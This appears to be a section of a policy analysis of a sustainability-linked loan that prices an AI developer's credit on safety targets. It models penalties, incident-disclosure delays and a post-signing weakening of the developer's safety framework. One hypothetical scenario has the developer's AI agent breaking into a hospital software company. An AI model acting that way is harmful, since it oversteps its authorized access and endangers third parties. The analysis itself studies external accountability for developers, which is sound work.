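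A rich developer might refuse the loan. Mayer Brown (2023) reports that market participants regularly debate whether margin adjustments justify a borrower's costs, and encourages borrowers to consider the extra liquidity a sustainability-linked loan might bring. Extra liquidity would not persuade Anthropic, which raised $26 billion in a private placement alongside its listing, five times the size of the specimen. The specimen does not offer a discount either. A developer would probably sign only to make its safety promises more believable to customers, regulators or its own staff.

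### Stronger consequences than a flat charge

Lenders could make the consequences harsher in three ways.

| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Cost to the lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Charge that doubles with each successive miss | $387.5 million over five years for one target | Lost income if the developer cancels |
| Stop on new drawings | Up to $5 billion of credit unavailable | Up to $62.5 million a year in margin |
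| Early repayment | Up to $5 billion due at once | Lost margin, and part of the loan if the developer cannot pay |

An escalating charge would start at 25 bp and reach 400 bp after five misses in a row. The fifth payment would be $200 million, still less than the $338 million in the first row of the delay table. The developer could also cancel the facility long before then. Under clause 5, it would owe the current year's charge but none for later years, so a charge much larger than the cost of replacing the facility would mostly lead it to cancel. The lenders' share should stay at $2.5 million per target as the charge rises, because otherwise they would gain $40 million from a fifth miss.

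Stopping new drawings would hardly matter to a company with Anthropic's cash, since $5 billion is less than 4% of what it held in June. It would matter far more to OpenAI, which was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At the 2026 pace, $5 billion would last just under six weeks. But the developer knows its results by December 31, and the lenders may not receive them until March 31. In between, it could draw the whole facility, and the lenders would have lent $5 billion to a company they had meant to restrain.

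Early repayment is the most dangerous of the three. A developer that suddenly needs $5 billion must still pay for computing capacity under contracts it cannot cancel. It can cut safety staff, outside testing and security work much more quickly, even though it needs to spend on them after a safety failure. It may not have profits to draw on either. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went back to making an operating loss in that quarter.

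Demanding early repayment would also put the lenders' own money at risk. Suppose it raised the chance of default by one percentage point, and the lenders expected to recover 40% of the loan in a default. Their expected loss would rise by $30 million, twelve times the $2.5 million they receive for a missed target, so they would be tempted to waive the right. A modest automatic payment may therefore influence a developer more than a severe remedy its banks are unlikely to use.

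If lenders want something stronger than the charge, a limited stop on drawings is the safest choice. It could apply only after the developer misses the same target twice in a row, and exempt any amount that the evaluator certifies the developer needs to fix the failure.

### An incident disclosed late

Suppose one of the developer's agents breaks into a hospital software company in 2028, when the target for KPI 1 is three days.

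| Date | What happens | What the lenders know |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2028 | Monitoring flags the agent, and staff close the alert as harmless | Nothing |
| March 20, 2028 | The software company finds the intrusion and contacts the developer | Nothing |
| March 22, 2028 | The developer confirms its agent's role to the company and the lenders | An intrusion happened, and the developer dates it from March 20 |
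| March 31, 2029 | The accountancy firm reports the March 3 alert | The developer took 19 days |
| April 30, 2029 | The developer pays $12.5 million | The matter is closed |

By the developer's account, it took two days and met the target. The $12.5 million charge depends on a log entry that the lenders would not have seen without the accountancy firm. If the developer refused to hand over the log, it would pay $1 million a month, and after three months the lenders would treat the target as missed. If staff had investigated the first alert properly and told the company on March 10, the delay would have been seven days and the charge would have been $5 million.

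This scenario exposes two weaknesses in the specimen. The lenders wait more than a year to learn the most important fact. They could shorten the wait by paying the accountancy firm to review each incident within 60 days. Also, once the developer has taken 19 days to report one incident, it saves nothing by reporting the next one in 2028 faster. A charge for each late notification, up to a yearly limit, would preserve the incentive for longer.

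### A framework loosened after signing

In June 2029 the developer rewrites its safety framework, cutting outside testing from 28 days to 14 and exempting models that only its own staff use. The lenders receive the new text within five business days. They cannot reverse the change, but nine months before the verifiers report, they know that the developer may miss its target for KPI 2.

The developer introduces four new models that year. An evaluator tests the first two for 28 days each and the third for 14. The fourth gets no outside test, although 600 employees use it. Under the framework as amended, three out of three models would count as properly tested, and the developer would owe nothing. Under Schedule 1, only two out of four count and the target was all four, so the developer pays $12.5 million on April 30, 2030.

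The developer may have had a good reason for the change. For example, it may now let evaluators examine training records, so that they learn as much in two weeks as they used to in four. It can then ask the evaluator to certify the new rule and the lenders to accept it. If they agree, the shorter period applies from January 1, 2030, so the developer must keep testing for 28 days until then or pay for 2029. Some developers will pay for a change that did no harm, but if changes took effect immediately, a developer that had already fallen short could seek an easier definition in December.

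The specimen ties its pricing only to the conduct that its two KPIs measure. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, lenders with this contract would have received the new policy within five business days but would have had no claim. To charge for such a change, they would need a third KPI tied to the pause commitment, which a developer unwilling to slow down on its own would probably not accept.
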